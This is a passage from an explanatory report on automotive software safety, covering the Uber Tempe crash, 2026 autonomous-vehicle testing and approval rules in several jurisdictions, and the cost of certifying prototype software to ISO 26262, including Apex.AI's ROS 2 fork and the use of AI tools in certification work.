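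The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. Operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and they told investigators that they met pedestrians who did the same in Tempe. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but its software still had no adequate way to handle it.

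### Would the standards have prevented it?

MISRA C would almost certainly not have prevented the crash. The NTSB identified no coding fault, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A programmer could write the one-second braking delay in a dozen lines of C that satisfy every MISRA guideline, and a unit test would confirm that the brakes stay off for exactly one second.

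The causes were in the design and the organisation:

| Contributing factor | Kind | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The software discarded a person's earlier positions after reclassifying them | Design | SOTIF analysis and tests with people pushing bicycles |
| It did not adequately expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Missing requirement | SOTIF analysis of the test route |
| It delayed braking without warning the driver | Design | An ISO 26262 hazard analysis of insufficient braking |
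| It switched off the Volvo's emergency braking | Integration | An ISO 26262 analysis of the change to the base car |
| One driver worked alone with little supervision | Organisation | A safety management system for test operations |

SOTIF fits the perception problem best, but in March 2018 the standard was still a draft. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and the software mostly did what its designers intended. Even so, a serious hazard analysis would have had to cover the case where the car fails to brake and the driver doesn't react. But if the engineers had rated controllability by assuming an attentive driver with hands near the wheel, as Uber's procedures required, they could have given the hazard a low rating and approved the same design.

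Part 2 of ISO 26262, on management, might have helped more than the software methods in Part 6. It calls for a safety plan, named responsibilities and a safety culture, all of which were missing or inadequate at Uber. But a company can put all of this in writing and still not check the recordings of its drivers. Compliance would probably have made the crash less likely, but it would not have guaranteed that the driver watched the road.

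Uber's corrections support this reading because most of them concerned design and supervision. Uber resumed public tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at up to 40 km/h and with two people in the car. A camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had also moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and had removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

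### What public-road tests require in 2026

The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. The state did not require companies to submit an application if they tested with a person in the car. Requirements elsewhere range from a code of practice to a detailed permit.

In Germany, a prototype needs a testing permit before it can drive on public roads. Loba and colleagues refer to section 16 of the AFGBV, the 2022 ordinance on vehicles with autonomous driving functions. They distinguish this permit from a project's own release decision, and caution against assuming that new, early-stage prototypes meet its requirements, for example on hardware integrity. UNICARagil's release process did not cover those requirements, which was acceptable for a demonstration on a test track. It is less clear how much ISO 26262 evidence the permit requires in practice.

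The UK government's *Code of Practice* says that trials need no permit. The law requires insurance, a roadworthy vehicle, and a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to take control. The operator may be outside the vehicle. Ignoring the rest of the code is not in itself an offence, but it may count against a team in court.

Under the code, teams should prepare a safety case in proportion to the trial and publish a shortened version. They should record the software version in every vehicle and test new versions on the bench and in simulation, then on a track, and finally on public roads. They should also consider using more than one safety driver. These details come from the November 2023 text. The UK government's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the page that tracks changes to the code, lists an update of 24 June 2026 that simplified and clarified the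 safety-driver requirements. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes a separate process for vehicles without a safety driver.

For safety cases, the code refers to PAS 1881, a British specification for trials, rather than ISO 26262. The current edition, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), covers trials with a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle. It sets requirements for the safety case and the safety management system that supports it, which is close to what Uber lacked.

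**California** has the most detailed rules of the three. It adopted new ones on 28 April 2026, as announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A company must test with a safety driver, then run driverless tests, and then apply for commercial use. Light vehicles must complete at least 50,000 test miles in each phase, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. If public safety requires it, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it drives.

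California DMV's regulation *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires test drivers to watch the road and the system and to be able to take over immediately. It also defines a safety case, whose description must cover the evidence for functional safety, SOTIF, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety, even for tests with a safety driver. The description must also address the company's safety management system and how the driving system fits into the base vehicle, including, for example, how modifications affect the base vehicle's safety features. Addressing that effect would have drawn attention to the Volvo's disabled emergency braking.

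California asks for functional safety without requiring ISO 26262. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single standard covers automated driving systems, so manufacturers must state which standards and methods they applied. They describe how their evidence supports the safety case but don't have to submit all of that evidence. Even a careful reviewer could miss a weak argument if the company doesn't submit the underlying tests.

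The department also stopped collecting reports of every disengagement (each time the automated mode switched off). Those reports included precautionary takeovers, so a cautious team could look worse than a reckless one. Companies now report a takeover only when the test driver steps in because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably.

These rules can apply to research teams as well as carmakers, because California's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing autonomous technology. To test a production car with an added driving stack on a Californian road, a university would have to describe its evidence for functional safety, even if ISO 26262 doesn't cover the prototype.

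## What it takes to turn prototype software into a product

A team testing a prototype can limit risk by choosing the road, the speed and the person behind the wheel. Once a company sells the software, it loses most of these protections, because customers drive where they like without a trained observer beside them. The safety argument then depends much more on the software and on how the company developed it.

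Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 is not a law in the United States or the European Union. Autonomous Vehicle International also finds no direct legal duty to follow it, but describes it as the accepted state of the art. A supplier that ignores the standard will still struggle to sell products that can steer or brake a car.

### Contracts and liability

A carmaker that buys a planner remains responsible for the safety case of the whole car. If the planner's supplier can't provide requirements, reviews or test reports, that safety case is incomplete. Carmakers therefore write the ASIL and the work products they expect into the contract. ISO 26262 calls the part of the contract that divides up the work a development interface agreement. A start-up may first come across the standard when a customer asks for documents the start-up hasn't written.

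Pangercic (2021), in *How Apex.AI Certified ROS 2 According to ISO 26262 ASIL-D*, told open-source developers that "one can not avoid it if you build production systems for automotive". Apex.AI benefits from this belief because it sells certified software, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) gives similar advice. The firm derives the duties of automated-driving developers, including traceability from requirements to tests, mainly from ISO 26262 and related standards.

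Product liability gives manufacturers another reason to follow ISO 26262. In the EU, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault, and ISO 26262 helps define the state of technology that a German manufacturer may use in its defence. Schildbach explains that only some US states allow this defence. Even so, a US manufacturer has a much stronger case if it can show that its safety work matched or exceeded industry best practice. Hardly any court had ruled on ISO 26262 by 2018, and Schildbach expected most cases to settle, as the Toyota case did.

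The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. If a court orders a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Missing development records could therefore hurt a company even if its code is good.

Compliance is not a complete defence against liability. A car could satisfy ISO 26262 and still fail to recognise a man carrying a cardboard box, and a court could call that a defect.

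### What approval rules required in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with the same technical requirements. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries write the first, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own law. Under the second, UN Regulation No. 185, an approval from one participating country is valid in the others.

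The rules use a competent human driver as the benchmark. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have their safety management systems audited and show that their simulations are credible.

Where they apply, these rules require a safety case but let the manufacturer choose its engineering methods. A manufacturer that doesn't follow ISO 26262 could still argue that its software copes with malfunctions, but it would have to persuade an auditor that its own method is as good as the one the rest of the industry uses, which is probably harder than following the standard.

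The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The regulation on EUR-Lex requires the manufacturer's safety concept to cover both faults and fault-free operation, which roughly corresponds to the division between ISO 26262 and SOTIF. The manufacturer must explain the software architecture and name its design methods and tools. The authority then checks whether the manufacturer followed the development process it declared, so a company that declares ISO 26262 has to show that it followed the standard.

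The manufacturer must keep the documents available for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. Few research projects have planned how to keep their test results that long. The manufacturer also remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life, even after the authority approves it.

The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. According to its recitals, reproduced by Europalov, the amendment adds safety requirements for automated valet parking so that authorities can approve cars with this function in unlimited numbers. It also brings definitions closer to the UN's.

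China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* lists three layers of compliance: a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety dossier and tests by a third party.

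Chinese law distinguishes mandatory standards, which products must meet before they can be sold, from recommended ones. GB/T 34590, the Chinese version of ISO 26262, is recommended, but *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) points out that a standard can gain legal force when a regulation, permit or contract relies on it. The voluntary 2024 predecessor of GB 44721 referred to GB/T 34590, as Code of China's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) shows. If a mandatory standard referred to it in the same way, parts of ISO 26262 could become binding.

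China's Supreme People's Court added guidance on liability in September 2026. Victims can claim compensation from the producer or seller if a vehicle defect caused the crash, and courts can require companies to hand over complete driving records. A draft traffic law would also make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations committed while the automation is active. A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

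**The United States** has no federal type approval, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN's global regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, so its adoption in Geneva did not change what a US company must do. For now, ISO 26262 matters in the US mainly through contracts, lawsuits and state permits such as California's.

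The UN texts will probably change. In November 2026, China, the EU, Japan, the United States and others asked for a mandate to amend them, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### What companies claim, and how UL 4600 fits in

A company that calls its product "certified" may mean several things. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that the chip designer Andes has an ASIL D certificate for its development process and separate ASIL D certificates for particular processors. The process certificate shows that the company has suitable procedures. The processor certificates cover specific designs, but not a car that contains one of those processors.

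Statements about driving systems need the same care. NVIDIA's "safety-certified" label covers only one of DRIVE AV's two stacks. Waymo describes its validation layer and comma says it observes ISO 26262, but neither statement means that a whole automated vehicle complies with the standard.

A company could certify its code and hardware to ISO 26262 and still be far from running a safe taxi service. That certification is the first entry in a list of remaining tasks that Pangercic borrowed from the 2021 safety self-assessment of Motional, a robotaxi company. The list also includes SOTIF, fallback systems, road tests, the training and work of operators, incident response and cybersecurity.

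The UL 4600 standard, first published in 2020, is meant to bring all of this into one safety case. It sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address, including maintenance and interaction with people outside the vehicle, but doesn't prescribe a development process or a maximum crash rate. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims at deployment.

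Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its car will not hit pedestrians at crossings. ISO 26262 work products can support the part of the argument about software faults that corrupt or suppress brake commands. The company also needs SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 evidence for the detector, and maintenance records to show that someone cleans the cameras. An assessor uses UL 4600 to evaluate whether the whole argument is sound. The assessor could accept evidence from outside ISO 26262, but the company must still address what happens when its software malfunctions.

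### Choosing a route for each component

A team with a working prototype has five main options, and will probably need several of them in the same car:

| Route | Best suited to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite from scratch | Small components that the team understands well, such as a controller | The new version may drive differently |
| Harden and certify | Stable software that many products can share | Tests, analysis and documents |
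| Qualify existing software | Libraries with a clear, limited function | Showing that it is good enough without its development records |
| Isolate behind certified parts | Planners and other code that changes often | The certified part must catch every dangerous output |
| Buy a certified component | Operating systems, middleware, processors | The supplier's assumptions must match the car |

A rewrite gives the team requirements, design and code that are consistent from the beginning. The prototype is still useful as a reference, because engineers can run both versions on the same recorded drives and investigate every difference. The outputs won't match exactly. For example, if passing a cyclist and waiting behind have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference in the last digit can change the decision. The team then has to decide whether both choices are acceptable, and the prototype's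 developers may never have written down the answer.

### How Apex.AI certified a fork of ROS 2

The best-documented example of hardening open-source software for cars is Apex.OS, Apex.AI's fork of ROS 2. ROS 2 passes messages between the components that drive the car, such as perception and planning, and a late or missing message can stop them.

Pangercic gives these figures for the first ASIL D certification, in 2021:

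| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Code | About 65,000 lines in 24 packages |
| Work | 14 person-years: one person for two years and twelve for one |
| Cost | More than $5 million, including tools and infrastructure |
| Tests | About 3,000 new ones, on top of 1,500 |
| Coverage | 100% of statements, branches and MC/DC |
| Safety requirements | About 300 from the failure analysis, technical safety concept and tool qualification |
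| Documents | About 100, or 2,000 printed pages |
| Audits | Five rounds by the certification company TÜV NORD |

The engineers began by removing features from each package, which left fewer to specify, test and analyse. They also changed the code to follow AUTOSAR's C++14 guidelines.

#### Memory, locks and exceptions

ROS 2 allocated memory while running. Apex.AI moved these allocations out of the running phase and replaced C++'s standard strings, lists and maps with its own versions.

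The engineers also removed calls that could block. A task that needs shared data normally waits for a lock, and if the task holding the lock never releases it, the first task waits forever. Apex.AI's replacement stops waiting after a set time. The program can then react, but someone has to decide what it should do without the data.

Exceptions were harder to handle. When a C++ program reports an error by "throwing" an exception, the system normally requests memory to store it, so a program that otherwise avoids the heap may need it when something goes wrong. Apex.AI changed the memory allocator to recognise these requests and serve them from a pool reserved in advance. If that pool is full, the program tries an emergency pool in the QNX operating system, and if that is also full, the process terminates. This is unlikely, but the car must still be designed to handle it.

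Apex.AI found no good commercial tool for detecting memory requests and blocking calls in a running program, so it wrote one that records them during tests. Pangercic argues that if the tests achieve full MC/DC, the tool can verify that no such calls remain.

Tests with full coverage could still miss heap allocations, because many C++ libraries store a short text inside the string itself and request heap memory only for a longer one. A test with the name "lidar" could run every line and condition without a memory request, while "front_left_lidar_points" would cause one on the same line. Replacing the standard string type solves this particular problem, but the tests still need realistic data as well as full coverage.

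#### What the tests and analysis found

Reaching full MC/DC and removing run-time memory requests took most of the time. Much of the code handled errors that almost never occur. For example, one function requests the time from the operating system and returns an error if the request fails. The system clock practically never fails during a test, so the engineers replaced it with a fake clock that always failed. The commercial coverage tool also had trouble with modern C++. It couldn't read one function until a bug in the tool was fixed, and in another case the engineers changed how they wrote the code.

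Some of the work done for the auditor also revealed real problems. One requirement was that a sleep function return immediately if the caller gives it zero or a negative time. When engineers traced this requirement to the code, they found that the function didn't do this, and corrected both the function and its tests. Another requirement, to check that a message sender was still active, had no test.

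The team also did a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), asking how each public function could fail and what would follow. For example, sending a message could take longer than expected. The solution was to monitor the length of the whole cycle and notify the application when it exceeds its limit. The FMEA led to 33 new safety requirements, and to 40 restrictions and 25 recommendations in the safety manual.

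In these examples, the process found faults that the existing tests had missed. Apex.AI did not publish failure rates for the two versions, so it is unclear how much safer the software became.

Apex.AI said in its announcement, *ROS 2 ISO 26262 Certification and Thank You* (2021), that certification would remove the only real argument against using ROS in production. That is true at most for Apex.AI's fork, because ordinary ROS 2 was not certified, and neither was the perception and planning software that people run on it. One reader asked whether the improvements would go back into the public code. A correction to the sleep function would help every user, but Apex.AI's business depends on selling a version with evidence that the public one lacks.

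### What the Apex.AI figures say about cost

Five million dollars for 65,000 lines is about $77 a line. The code largely existed already, and the 14 person-years spent on it amount to about 4,600 lines per person per year, or 21 per working day.

At the same rate, the 566,000 lines of C and C++ in Apollo 5.0 would cost about $44 million and take 122 person-years. This estimate is not usable, because some factors would raise it and others would lower it.

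A driving stack could cost more per line because learned perception and closed GPU libraries are harder to specify and check than a sleep function. It also has more components, and so more interactions to analyse.

But much of a stack may not need ASIL D, and a team could delete features that its car doesn't use. Some of Apex.AI's expenses, such as its memory-tracing tool, were also one-time. The $77 is the cost per line of the code that remained after Apex.AI removed features, so the cost per line of the original packages was lower.

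The figure comes from the company that sells the finished software, and its product looks like better value if doing the work in-house is expensive. But the figure is a lower limit ("more than $5 million"), and it excludes what the customer must spend to use the software safely.

Maintenance adds to the cost. Suppose each update costs 5% of the first certification, or $250,000. Twenty updates would then cost as much as the original project, and a team that changes its planner every week would make that many in five months. This makes the route much more attractive for middleware, which can stay stable for years, than for a planner.

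### Buying a safety element out of context

The economic case for a safety element out of context is that carmakers can share the cost of certifying it. If ten carmakers share a $5 million certification, each pays $500,000 before the seller's profit.

One option for ROS-compatible middleware is eProsima's Safe DDS, which handles the communication underneath ROS 2. eProsima has renewed its ASIL D certification from version 2.0 to 3.0, and a depth camera already on sale uses the certified version. The company suggests that teams build their prototype on its free version, Fast DDS, and switch to Safe DDS for production. Switching is easier than rewriting a message system, but the team should repeat its timing tests, because a planner tuned to one pattern of delays may behave differently with another.

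Certified hardware is also available. Andreasyan and colleagues report that an Andes processor based on the open RISC-V design achieved ASIL D certification in 2025. A company could combine such a processor with QNX and certified middleware and run its uncertified research planner on top. The certificates would all still be valid, but the planner would be no safer, except that it would run on a more dependable computer.

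The buyer has to meet the conditions in each safety manual. Apex.AI's FMEA alone added 40 restrictions, and the buyer has to check that the application complies with each one. The components also have to suit each other. For instance, Apex.AI's exception handling falls back on an emergency pool in QNX, so a buyer who moved the software to another operating system would have to analyse that failure again.

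### Qualifying software that already exists

Most prototypes contain libraries that nobody sells in a certified version or wants to rewrite. Part 8 of ISO 26262 provides a way to qualify existing components, but it works poorly for large open-source software. ISO/PAS 8926, published in 2024, adds a framework for software developed without following ISO 26262.

Under the August 2023 draft of ISO/PAS 8926, the team first classifies the component by how much they know about its origin and development and by how complex it is. Poor records make hidden faults more likely, and complexity makes faults harder to find. The classification determines whether ordinary qualification under Part 8 is suitable or whether the component is "Class II" and needs further work.

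For a Class II component, the team has to evaluate whether the software suits its purpose and then verify how the car uses it. The team looks at possible failures, unused functions, and the memory and computing time required. If there is too little evidence for the component itself, the team can add safety mechanisms around it. The evidence belongs in the safety case, and independent reviewers check it.

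The solver in Apollo's controller, qpOASES, makes a good test of the idea. A team could deal with its main failures like this:

| Possible failure | Protection outside the solver |
|---|---|
| It takes too long | Limit the number of iterations, and use a watchdog |
| It returns commands that break a limit | Check the result against every limit |
| It reports that no solution exists | Switch to a prepared fallback |
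| It returns a permitted but poor answer | Compare the cost with that of a simple alternative |

Checking the solver's commands against the limits takes little computation. The solver looks for commands *x* that satisfy *Ax* ≤ *b*, so the check only has to multiply *A* by *x* and compare the result with *b*. With 20 limits and 10 commands, that takes 200 multiplications, compared with 20,000 operations in a single iteration of the earlier example. The team can develop this check to the required ASIL without understanding every line of the solver.

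But if the car's speed is wrong, *A* and *b* may be wrong too, and the check will accept a dangerous command. The approach also works much less well for a pedestrian detector, because no equally simple calculation shows that the detector hasn't missed anyone.

According to ISO's draft, some software is too complex to handle in this way. A company can set an upper limit on complexity, and the draft does not recommend using components that exceed it. This rule is sensible for a research stack with dozens of libraries, although it may rule out the library the prototype depends on most.

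### Linux and shared platforms

Linux is the hardest commonly used component to certify. Its kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and certifying just ten million of them at Apex.AI's rate would cost about $770 million, so nobody is likely to certify all of Linux that way.

Companies have certified restricted versions of Linux for particular uses. Elektrobit announced a Linux product for ASIL B applications in 2024, with software outside Linux that supervises it. Red Hat announced an ASIL B certification for its in-vehicle Linux in May 2025. With these products, a team can keep more of a prototype's software environment. But ASIL B is not enough for a component that is solely responsible for meeting an ASIL D steering goal, so the car still needs a suitable decomposition or a separate computer for its critical commands. Certifying the operating system also doesn't qualify the Python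 packages and GPU libraries that a research team has installed on it.

Carmakers are also trying to share the work. The Eclipse Foundation's S-CORE project is developing an open-source software core for vehicles, with requirements and safety evidence alongside the code. In June 2025, eleven companies, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, agreed to cooperate on open-source vehicle software more broadly.

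This could remove one weakness of ordinary open-source projects, which publish code but not the reasoning an assessor needs. A shared FMEA could also have more reviewers than one supplier can pay for. Each carmaker would still have to check the assumptions against its own vehicle, and somebody must still be responsible for correcting the software ten years after a car goes on sale. A volunteer project can't easily promise that, so companies will probably keep paying for supported versions of free code.

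### Can AI tools reduce the cost?

Andreasyan and colleagues divide the cost of certification as follows:

total cost = failure analysis + verification + tool qualification + fault injection + audits + re-certification.

The paper proposes using language models to draft failure analyses and link requirements to evidence, and other kinds of machine learning to choose which faults to inject. Because a language model can invent a link or a test result, the proposed system would connect it to a database of verified relationships between requirements, code, tests and clauses of the standard. The paper is a research plan and does not measure any savings.

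The evaluation of an AI coding assistant on 822 automotive functions is more direct evidence, but it concerns code. Apex.AI already had most of its code, and much of the expense was in tests and analysis. An AI tool that wrote most of the 3,000 tests could have saved a lot of work, especially on tests for errors such as the failing clock, where the expected result is obvious.

For the sleep function, a tool given only the code could generate a test that expects the function's existing, faulty handling of negative times. The test would pass and increase coverage without exposing the fault. A tool also given the requirement might find the fault, as the engineers did. Teams should therefore generate tests from requirements and use the code mainly to find what the tests have not reached.

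If the same model produces the code, the test and the failure analysis, it may repeat an error in interpreting a requirement across all three, and comparing them won't reveal it. A second model may help, but models trained on similar material can make the same mistake, as independent programming teams do. People who know the vehicle still have to review the requirements, and ISO 26262 expects independent confirmation.

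If documents become easier to produce, the bottleneck could also shift from writing them to reviewing them. At ten minutes a page, reading Apex.AI's 2,000 pages once takes about 330 hours, or two months for one person. If a tool can produce a new set overnight for every software update, a company will need a reliable way to show its assessor which pages have changed and why the others are still valid.
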